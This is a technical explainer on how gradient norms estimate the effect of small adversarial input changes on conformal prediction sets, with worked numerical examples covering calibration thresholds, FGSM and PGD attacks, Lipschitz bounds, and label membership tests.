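# The gradient norm of a classifier's score and how far small input changes can push its prediction set

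## Prediction sets, thresholds and input perturbations

A prediction set is a list of labels that a classifier returns for one input instead of a single best guess. For a blurred photograph with two strong candidates, the list might be "cat, dog". Conformal prediction, the best-known method for building such lists, guarantees that the list contains the right label with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 90%. This guarantee holds for ordinary inputs but not for inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, and with neural networks a very slight alteration can change the list. The gradient norm, which anyone with access to the network's weights can compute at a single input, gives a first estimate of how large an effect a small alteration can have.

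### From an input to a score for every label

A neural network with K possible labels maps an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, to K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits. A higher logit means more support for that label, but logits have no fixed scale, and adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing that matters. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

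p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose, for example, that an invented network with the labels cat, dog and truck gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

These numbers look like probabilities, but they are often wrong as probabilities. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, give this as a reason not to rely on them as a measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction gets by without their being right. It needs only a score s(x,y), a number for every pair of input and label that measures how badly the label fits the input. The usual example is s(x,y) = 1 − p_y(x), which gives cat 0.335, dog 0.755 and truck 0.910. Lower is better. (Some papers, Zargarbashi and colleagues' among them, use scores for which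 higher is better and keep the labels above a threshold. The results carry over with the inequalities reversed.)

### Split conformal prediction

What remains is to decide how high a score a label may have and still make the list. Split conformal prediction settles this with labelled examples that the network has never seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure:

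1. Hold out n labelled examples from training, perhaps 500. These form the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the score of its true label.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, compute the score of every label and return C(x) = {y : s(x,y) ≤ q}.

Suppose ten calibration examples have true-label scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.36, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.85. For a target of 80%, (10+1) × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.62. In the picture above, only cat scores low enough, so the set is {cat}. For a target of 90%, the same calculation gives 9.9, so q is the tenth score, 0.85, and the set becomes {cat, dog}. A target of 95% would require an eleventh score, but there are only ten. As Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out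 in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, the method makes sense only for α of at least 1/(n+1), here about 0.09. Below that, only the full list of labels is guaranteed to meet the target.

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. For a fresh example (X, Y),

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new example and the ten calibration examples come from the same source in no particular order, the new example's true-label score is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. Ignoring ties, it lies at or below the ninth-lowest calibration score when its rank is nine or lower, which happens with probability 9/11, or about 82%. In general, with n calibration examples and no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with 500 examples it exceeds the target by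 at most 0.2 percentage points. The argument also holds for a poor network, which gives large sets but still has the right coverage.

Exchangeability is the precise form of "in no particular order". Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeability is the only assumption about the data that the guarantee requires.

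Coverage is also an average over both inputs and draws of the calibration set. If a fifth of all pictures are hard, a method with 90% coverage may cover 98% of the easy ones and only 58% of the hard ones. So even without an attack, the guarantee does not apply to each picture individually.

### The attacker's ball

An attacker takes a clean input x and submits a nearby x′ instead. "Nearby" needs a norm, to measure the size of the change, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. Together they define a ball around the input:

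B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so its "ball" is a cube, and the attacker may change every coordinate by the full budget at once.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. The running example is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, which allows every colour value to move up or down by as much as eight levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) originally motivated the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of the data, since an image file would discard any change smaller than one level. The now-conventional budget of 8/255 allows considerably larger changes.

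The attack budget is still a convention, though a widely shared one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes its models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the leaderboard has one track at ℓ∞ 8/255 and another at ℓ2 0.5. These two budgets allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and moving each by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A statement about how far an attack can push a score therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

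Attacks within the 8/255 budget lower the accuracy of even networks designed to resist them. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. Its robustness comes largely from adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

An attacker who can read the network's weights uses the gradient, because it is impossible to try every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball. The gradient of a function with respect to its input is a list of the rates at which the function rises as each coordinate rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass.

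Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss that training minimises, a measure of how badly the network does on the true label. The attacker looks only at the sign of each entry, raises the colour value by the full ε where the sign is positive, and lowers it by ε where the sign is negative. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 brought the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. That budget is eight times the size of 8/255, though MNIST images are almost pure black and white and a person can still read the altered digits.

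The same step works against prediction sets. The standard training loss is −log p_y(x), and the score is 1 − p_y(x). Both rise exactly when p_y falls, so their gradients point in the same direction and have the same signs. An attack built to cause a wrong answer therefore also raises the true label's score. To bring a wrong label into the set, the attacker steps in the direction that lowers that label's score.

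FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient can change on the way to the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the standard multi-step attack, recomputes the gradient at each step. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step by the signs of the gradient. After each step, any colour value that has moved further than ε from its original is set back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 is moved back inside it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 iterations by default. Four such steps are enough to get from the centre of the ball to its surface, so nearly all the iterations are spent searching for a better point within the ball.

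According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the inventors of PGD ran it from many random starting points, found that the runs ended at similar local maxima, and argued that no attack relying on gradients alone could do better. Their evidence comes from experiments on particular networks. PGD proves that a harmful input exists when it finds one, but a failed run doesn't rule one out.

### What an attack does to the set

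The threshold q comes from clean examples. If an attacker then raises the true-label score of the test input, that score tends to rank higher among the calibration scores instead of being equally likely to take each rank. The scores are no longer exchangeable, so the counting argument fails. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell to about 30%, against a target of 90%.

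Let F_clean(q) be the share of true-label scores at or below q on clean inputs, and F_adv(q) the same share under attack. Coverage under attack is F_adv(q). *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that this coverage can fall to zero if the attack drives the true label's probability close to zero on every input.

The coverage guarantee fails because of the mismatch between calibration and test data, not the perturbation itself. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, observe that the guarantee returns if the calibration examples undergo the same attack as the test examples. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, likewise recover the exchangeable case when the two attack strengths are equal.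 However, a defender seldom knows the attack in advance, and calibrating on attacked examples can produce larger prediction sets. When Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and test examples, coverage for one adversarially trained network stayed between 89% and 90%, but the average CIFAR-10 set grew from 1.51 labels on clean images to 3.97 under PGD with 40 steps and 4.02 under their own attack, which was designed to enlarge sets. The sets grow much more for networks without adversarial training. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that these networks had good coverage under strong attacks, but their sets contained nearly all the labels, compared with averages of 1.03 labels on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on clean images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

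Part of the growth that Bao and colleagues measured comes from the threshold q, because calibrating on attacked examples raises q and lets in more labels across all inputs. Holding q fixed shows what the attacker alone can do. The example below uses the same invented picture, whose true label is cat, with q = 0.62 and two possible attacks.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Score of cat | Score of dog | Score of truck | Prediction set |
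|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 (clean) | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 | {cat} |
| 1.4, 1.6, 0.0 | 0.595 | 0.505 | 0.900 | {cat, dog} |
| 1.2, 1.8, 0.0 | 0.680 | 0.417 | 0.904 | {dog} |

In the second row, the attack has added an extra label to the set. The top label is already wrong, so an ordinary classifier would have failed here. The set still contains the true label, so coverage is intact, but the longer list tells the user less. In the last row, the attack has removed the true label from the set, which Zargarbashi and colleagues take as the attacker's goal against conformal prediction.

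Both harms depend on the extremes of the score over the ball B_ε(x), a formulation that Massena and colleagues use. An attacker can remove a label if its highest score in the ball is above q, and can add a label if its lowest score there is at or below q. For neural networks, the exact extremes are often too hard to compute. Some methods replace them with proven bounds, which restores the coverage guarantee but makes the prediction sets larger. The gradient norm takes much less computation and uses only the clean input to estimate how far an attacker with budget ε can move each label's score.

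## What the gradient norm says about a small perturbation

### The linear estimate

Fix an input x and one label y, and write δ for the attacker's change, so that the submitted input is x′ = x + δ. Let g = ∇ₓs(x,y) be the gradient of that label's score at the clean input. It has d entries, one for each colour value. If the score is differentiable at x, then

s(x+δ, y) = s(x,y) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + r(δ).

Here ⟨g, δ⟩ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is the change in each colour value times the matching rate, summed over all the colour values. The remainder r(δ) shrinks faster than δ. Qian and Xing expand the score 1 − p_y in the same way in their analysis of attacks on conformal prediction.

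Without the remainder, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can be chosen independently between −ε and ε, so coordinate i adds at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The maximum total is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The maximising δ is the FGSM step with the score in place of the training loss, so this one-step attack maximises the linear term without any search.

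Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨g, δ⟩ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along the gradient. The best step is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which raises the linear term by ε‖g‖₂. This step changes each colour value in proportion to the score's sensitivity to it, whereas the sign step changes them all by the same amount.

Both results are cases of one formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ⟨g, δ⟩ = ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨g, u⟩.

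‖g‖\* is the dual norm of g. For an attacker with an ℓp budget, it is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zhao (2026) derives this in *From Approximation to Emergence* from Hölder's inequality, the general form of Cauchy–Schwarz. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, because the attacker does best to put the whole change into the most sensitive colour value. In the linear estimate, reversing the sign of δ lowers the score by as much as δ raised it, so the score can rise or fall by up to ε‖g‖\*.

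### A worked example

Suppose every entry of the gradient is 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. The ℓ1 norm is 3,072 × 0.001 ≈ 3.07, and the ℓ2 norm is √3072 × 0.001 ≈ 0.055. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 then moves the score by about 0.096, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves it by about 0.028.

A change of 8/255 to a single colour value would move this score by only 0.00003. The effect comes from adding up thousands of such contributions, all with the harmful sign. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness of linear models to this accumulation. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the growth rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). Standard initial weights get smaller as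 a neuron receives more inputs, so with d inputs the gradient entries shrink like 1/√d and the total effect grows like √d instead of d. Their proof covers a wide class of networks before training.

The ℓ∞ figure in the example is larger than the ℓ2 figure only because its budget allows a larger perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose comparing norms at budgets that allow the same typical change per coordinate, which means multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by √d to get the ℓ2 budget. That gives an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 and a score change of 1.74 × 0.055 = 0.096, which matches the ℓ∞ figure exactly only because all the gradient entries have the same size. If the gradient had a single nonzero entry of 0.055, its ℓ2 norm would be unchanged and an ℓ2 attack with budget 0.5 would still move the score by 0.028, but the ℓ∞ attack would move it by only 0.0017. The two norms can therefore rank two images'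 sensitivity in opposite orders, so a gradient norm is informative only if it matches the attack.

The formula also doesn't account for the limits on colour values, which must stay between 0 and 1. If a tenth of the values in the example were already at the limit the attacker would push them towards, the ℓ∞ estimate would fall from 0.096 to 0.087. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) handles such limits by maximising only over the part of the ball that contains valid images.

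### Why the estimate is not a bound

Three claims about the gradient are easy to confuse. The gradient norm at x gives the leading term of the score's change. The largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball bounds that change. A limit on how fast the gradient changes bounds the error in using the leading term alone.

No formula that uses only ε and the gradient norm at x can bound the change in the score. For example, the one-dimensional function s(x) = x² has zero gradient at x = 0, so the linear estimate of the change is zero for every budget, but the function rises by ε² at the edge of the ball. The function s(x) = 1000x² also has zero gradient at x = 0, but it rises by 1000ε².

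The estimate can also be too high. The function s(x) = x − 10x² has slope 1 at zero, so for ε = 0.1 the estimate is 0.1, but the function rises by at most 0.025, at x = 0.05. For the score 1 − p_y, a gradient norm of 50 and a budget of 8/255 give an estimate of 1.57, which is impossible because the score lies between 0 and 1.

For logistic regression, the one-step attack is exactly the worst case, because the logit is a linear function of the input and the sign step moves it as far as any change in the ℓ∞ ball can. In Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raises the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. The estimate of how far the score moves is still approximate, because the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

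For neural networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate at any finite budget, though their experiments suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and found that average gradient norm and vulnerability to attack followed almost the same curve whatever the training method. But their attacks changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, less than a sixth of the usual budget of 8/255. The result supports the first-order estimate for very small attacks but doesn't show whether it holds at the usual budget.

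### A true bound from the whole ball

The mean value theorem turns gradients into a bound. For a differentiable score and any δ in the budget, some point ξ on the straight line from x to x + δ satisfies

s(x+δ, y) − s(x,y) = ⟨∇s(ξ,y), δ⟩.

There is no remainder, but the gradient now belongs to an unknown point ξ. Hölder's inequality bounds the right-hand side by ε‖∇s(ξ,y)‖\*. Since the ball is convex, the whole line lies inside it, and so does ξ. Let

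L = max over x′ in B_ε(x) of ‖∇s(x′,y)‖\*

be the local Lipschitz constant. Then the score cannot rise or fall by more than εL, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Hein and Andriushchenko use essentially this argument for the difference between two class outputs, and it works in the same way for a score. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw the bound in one dimension as a double cone with its tip at the clean input and sides of slope L and −L. The graph of the function has to stay inside the cone.

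For s(x) = x² at zero, the steepest slope in the ball is 2ε, so the bound is 2ε². This is twice the true rise of ε², because the bound uses the slope at the edge of the ball for the whole distance from the centre. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the bound is exact and equals the linear estimate. For any score with a continuous gradient, the bound and the linear estimate also approach each other as ε shrinks, because the gradient throughout the ball approaches the gradient at x.

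A local L can give a much tighter bound than a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. The global constant reflects the sharp changes, so it gives a poor bound for an input in the middle of a flat region. For networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

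The gradient norm at x takes one backpropagation pass to compute, but L is harder to compute because it is a maximum over a ball in thousands of dimensions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that exact methods work only for small ReLU networks, so larger networks need looser bounds. Calculating gradients at a sample of points is not enough to find L, because the sample may miss the steepest point.

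### How far off the estimate can be

The last of the three claims puts a number on the linearisation error. Suppose that within the ball the gradient changes at a rate of at most β in the ℓ2 norm:

‖∇s(x′,y) − ∇s(x,y)‖₂ ≤ β‖x′ − x‖₂.

After a fraction t of the way from x to x + δ, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖₂. Its contribution to the remainder over the next small stretch of the line is therefore at most βt‖δ‖₂² per unit of t. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

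|s(x+δ, y) − s(x,y) − ⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ β‖δ‖₂²/2 ≤ βε²/2.

Because this holds for every δ in the ℓ2 ball, no attack can raise the score by more than ε‖g‖₂ + βε²/2. A step of length ε along the gradient raises it by at least ε‖g‖₂ − βε²/2. The largest increase is therefore within βε²/2 of the linear estimate ε‖g‖₂, and the same holds for the size of the largest decrease. For s(x) = x² at zero, β = 2 and the linear estimate is 0, but the largest increase is ε², so the error equals the full margin βε²/2.

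The linear term grows in proportion to ε and the margin in proportion to ε². They are equal when

ε = 2‖g‖₂/β.

Below this budget, the inequality guarantees that the step along the gradient raises the score. At or above it, the inequality no longer guarantees any increase. The estimate may still be good there, because β describes the fastest change of the gradient in any direction, and the score may curve much less along the attacker's path.

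In the example with ‖g‖₂ = 0.055, the estimate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 0.028. If β = 0.1, the margin at that budget is 0.0125, so the largest increase is between 0.015 and 0.040. The margin equals the estimate only at a budget of about 1.1. If β = 1, they are equal at a budget of 0.11. At a budget of 0.5 the margin is then 0.125, more than four times the estimate, so the estimate is of little use.

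Of two inputs with the same β, the one with the smaller gradient norm looks safer, but its estimate is reliable over a smaller range of budgets. Where the gradient is zero, as in the x² example, this range has length zero.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the margin grows with the input dimension d. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so the margin becomes βdε²/2. With 3,072 colour values, a budget of 8/255 and β = 0.1, the margin is 0.151, which exceeds the linear estimate of 0.096. The estimate is therefore not usable for the ℓ∞ attack, although it was for the ℓ2 attack with the same β.

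Many networks have no finite β because their neurons use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the network's gradient can jump too. Hein and Andriushchenko replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^{αx})/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows and whose slope is the sigmoid function of αx. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/4, not 1 as some earlier work stated, so the slope changes at a rate of up to α/4. This maximum rate grows without limit as the approximation approaches ReLU. The mean-value bound still holds for ReLU networks, as Weng and colleagues show by using the slope in each direction from a point instead of an ordinary gradient.

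### Worst and random directions

The dual norm appears in the estimate because the attacker chooses δ after seeing the gradient. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. Let δ = εv, where v is a random unit vector in d dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the first points along g. The linear term is then ε‖g‖₂v₁. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so v₁ is typically about 1/√d in size and is as often negative as positive.

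The input has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. The worst ℓ2 change of length 0.5 moved the example score by 0.028, while a random change of that length typically moves it about 1/55 as much, or 0.0005. The chance that a random direction has even half the worst-case effect is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so no feasible amount of random testing would come close to the attacker's result.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the corresponding result for the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's top label changes. If the boundary is flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to cross it. If an attacker can choose any change within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is √(d/m), so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as long as the worst-case one. Fawzi and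 colleagues tested this on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. At m = d/100, the average measured ratio was 4% to 10% above the prediction. Their table does not include a single random direction (m = 1), where individual results vary much more.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the advantage of the worst direction over a random one depends on how the gradient is spread over the inputs. If a coin toss decides whether each colour value goes up or down by ε, the linear term is typically about ε‖g‖₂, compared with ε‖g‖₁ for the worst direction. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √d when all entries have the same size, and 1 when a single entry carries the whole gradient. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, find the same ratio, up to constants, for noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball. They also show that the ratio is of order √d for gradients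 that point in a random direction. This helps explain why VGG-19, a large image classifier, still gave most images the same label after Franceschi and colleagues compressed the images' colours to as few as 3 bits, a clearly visible distortion.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with noise no larger than ε, the attack's limit on the change to each pixel. The networks misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise was a random ±ε for each pixel, and 90.4% when it was uniform between −ε and ε. The error rate was 89.4% after training without noise and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

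Testing along random directions can also make the linear estimate look more accurate than it is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes successful attacks to networks being close to linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. A test of the estimate should therefore use the direction an attacker would take.

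## When a single label enters or leaves the set

The linear estimate gives the largest change an attacker can make to a label's score, but the prediction set changes only if the score crosses the threshold. A label's slack measures how far its score is from the threshold:

slack = q − s(x,y).

A label is in the set exactly when its slack is zero or positive. Zero slack is enough because the set includes labels with scores equal to q.

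### The membership test

To remove a label, the attacker has to raise its score by more than its slack. To add one, the attacker has to lower its score by at least the absolute slack. In the linear estimate the score can move by up to ε‖g‖\* either way, where g is the gradient of that label's score. So, to first order, label y can change sides when

|q − s(x,y)| ≤ ε‖g‖\*.

(At exact equality an outside label gets in, but an inside label only reaches the threshold and stays.) Dividing by the gradient norm gives the estimated distance:

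d̂(x,y) = |q − s(x,y)| / ‖g‖\*.

If the score s(x,y) were linear in x with gradient g, the smallest ℓ2 change that brings label y to the threshold q would be δ = (q − s(x,y)) g/‖g‖₂². The size of this change, |q − s(x,y)|/‖g‖₂, is the estimated distance to the threshold. The change points along the gradient if the label is in the set and against it if the label is outside. If the gradient is zero and the slack |q − s(x,y)| is not, the estimated distance is infinite.

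*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves the matching result for paraphrases that fool a text classifier. In the paper's linearised model, a paraphrase can flip the prediction if and only if the budget times the classifier's sensitivity exceeds the margin.

Slack is a difference between scores, while the estimated distance is the size of a change to the input. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for ordinary classifiers. The margin at the output is easy to compute exactly, but the distance in input space, which determines resistance to attack, is intractable for deep networks.

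A label's fragility therefore depends on how large its slack is relative to its gradient norm. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) offers evidence that both quantities matter, from a very different kind of attack in which language models choose among answer options while their peers all back a wrong one. Coverage fell most on questions where the correct option's probability had been just above the threshold. The differences between models, however, came mainly from how far that probability dropped. It fell by 0.15 for Gemma, whose coverage stayed near the 90% target, and by 0.75 for Qwen, whose coverage fell to 61%. These experiments involve no norm budget or gradients, so they don't test the formula itself.

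### An example with three labels

Suppose an input has two coordinates and three possible labels, A, B and C. The score is 1 − p_y and the threshold is q = 0.75, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.25 to be in the set. The clean set is {A, B}.

| Label | Probability | Slack | Gradient of the probability | ℓ2 norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.37 | (1.2, −0.5) | 1.300 | 0.285 |
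| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.17 | (−0.4, −0.1) | 0.412 | 0.412 |

The three gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Each score's gradient is the negative of the corresponding probability's gradient, so the two have the same norm.

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.06, the attacker can move A's score by 0.078, B's by 0.060 and C's by 0.025. Only B's possible move exceeds its slack. To remove B, the attacker steps along the gradient of B's score, (0.8, −0.6). At full budget, the step is (0.048, −0.036). The linear estimate of B's probability is then 0.30 − 0.0384 − 0.0216 = 0.24, just below the level needed to stay in the set. A's probability rises to 0.696, C's falls to 0.064, and the set becomes {A}.

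A has the largest gradient norm of the three, yet it is nearly six times as far from the threshold as B. If calibration had instead set the threshold at a probability of 0.09, C would have a slack of −0.01 and an estimated distance of 0.024. It would then be the only label within reach of the same attacker, even though it has the smallest gradient norm.

### How far the test can be wrong

The estimated distance can be too long or too short. For s(x) = x² at x = 1 and a threshold of 4, the estimate is 3/2 = 1.5, but the true distance is 1. For s(x) = √x at x = 1 and a threshold of 2, the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, but the true distance is 3.

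Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show what can be guaranteed when the linearisation error has a known bound. Let r be the largest such error anywhere in the ball. If ε‖g‖\* is greater than the absolute slack plus r, some attack moves the label into or out of the set. If it is less than the absolute slack minus r, no attack does. Between these two values, the test is inconclusive.

In the three-label example, suppose the gradient of each score changes at a rate of at most β, so that r is at most βε²/2 = 0.0018β. B's possible move exceeds its slack by 0.01, so the attacker can certainly remove B if β is below about 5.6. The attacker certainly cannot change whether C is in the set if β is below about 80, or whether A is in the set if β is below about 160. The test is least reliable for labels whose estimated distance is close to the budget.

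*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) checks the estimate on trained ReLU networks. It plots a network's output along the gradient from each of 200 test points and marks where the output reaches zero. The estimate was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved as the networks grew to 6.4 million parameters. But the test was favourable to the estimate. The inputs had only ten coordinates, and most points were probably already close to a decision boundary, since each lay between the boundaries of two classifiers that disagreed about it.

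An attacker can also correct the linear estimate by recomputing the gradient after each step. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) steps to where the linear estimate places the boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, because the procedure often ends exactly on the boundary. For a prediction set, the boundary is where s(x,y) − q = 0. The one-step estimate can be smaller than the true distance to this boundary. A successful run crosses the boundary, so the length of its perturbation is an upper limit on that distance, though a shorter perturbation may also cross it.

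### The inner and outer sets

Applying the test to every label gives two further sets at the same input. Write g_y for the gradient of label y's score.

- The estimated inner set holds the labels predicted to survive any attack within the budget: {y : s(x,y) + ε‖g_y‖\* ≤ q}.
- The estimated outer set holds the labels that are in already or that some attack could admit: {y : s(x,y) − ε‖g_y‖\* ≤ q}.

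The clean set always lies between them. For the three-label example, they change with the budget as follows:

| ℓ2 budget | Estimated inner set | Estimated outer set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| 0.06 | {A} | {A, B} |
| 0.30 | empty | {A, B} |
| 0.45 | empty | {A, B, C} |

An empty inner set means that each label can be removed by some perturbation, though not necessarily the same one. The last row also uses the linear estimate beyond its valid range, since a budget of 0.45 would let B's probability fall to −0.15.

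Massena and colleagues define the exact versions, the restrictive and conservative prediction sets, using the true highest and lowest scores in the ball instead of s(x,y) ± ε‖g_y‖\*. For any input the attacker submits within the budget, the prediction set contains the restrictive set and lies inside the conservative one. This still holds if the restrictive set is missing labels or the conservative set has extra ones, so a method can use approximations that make only those errors.

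Both gradient-based sets are only estimates, because they can err in either direction. For example, if a label is in the prediction set and its score has zero gradient at x, the label stays in the estimated inner set at every budget, even if a tiny change to x would remove it from the prediction set.

Neither set depends on which label is correct. If C were the true label, an attack that added C to the prediction set would correct the set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about ordinary classifiers, where flipping a wrong prediction can correct it. They therefore distinguish whether a prediction can flip from whether an attacker can cause an error.

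A defender sees only the submitted input x′, not the clean input x, but can centre the ε-ball on x′. Because x lies within that ball, the exact outer set computed over it includes every label in the clean prediction set. A gradient-based estimate of the outer set, however, depends on the gradient at x′, which the attacker chose.

### Comparison with the top label

Before anyone applied this kind of estimate to prediction sets, researchers used it to ask when a classifier's single best guess changes. The top label c loses its place to a rival j when their logits tie. Both logits depend on the input, so the estimate needs their difference and the gradient of that difference:

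|z_c − z_j| / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖\*.

The smallest value of this ratio over all rival labels estimates how far the input must move before the top label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the ratio to choose each step of their attack. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the perturbations they found had an ℓ2 length averaging 0.19% of the image's. Elsayed and colleagues build the ratio into a training loss that pushes the boundary away from the training examples. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) keeps the ratio's sign, so a negative distance marks an example on the wrong side of the boundary.

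The gradient of a single logit is a poor predictor of whether a label enters or leaves the set. If a perturbation raises every logit by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, even though each logit may have a large gradient in that direction.

For a prediction set, the label competes with the fixed number q instead of another logit. Since q doesn't depend on x, the gradient of q − s(x,y) is just −∇ₓs(x,y), and one label's gradient is enough. Rival labels still have an influence, because with a softmax score it enters through the score itself:

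∇p_y = p_y(∇z_y − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ).

Testing whether a label y enters or leaves the set takes one backpropagation pass, without comparing y with each of the other labels separately, so testing all K labels takes K passes. Testing whether the top label changes requires comparing it with every rival. To save computation on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Elsayed and colleagues compared the true label only with its highest-scoring rival. This shortcut can miss the nearest boundary, since a lower-scoring rival may be closer in input space if the logit difference between it and the true label changes faster.

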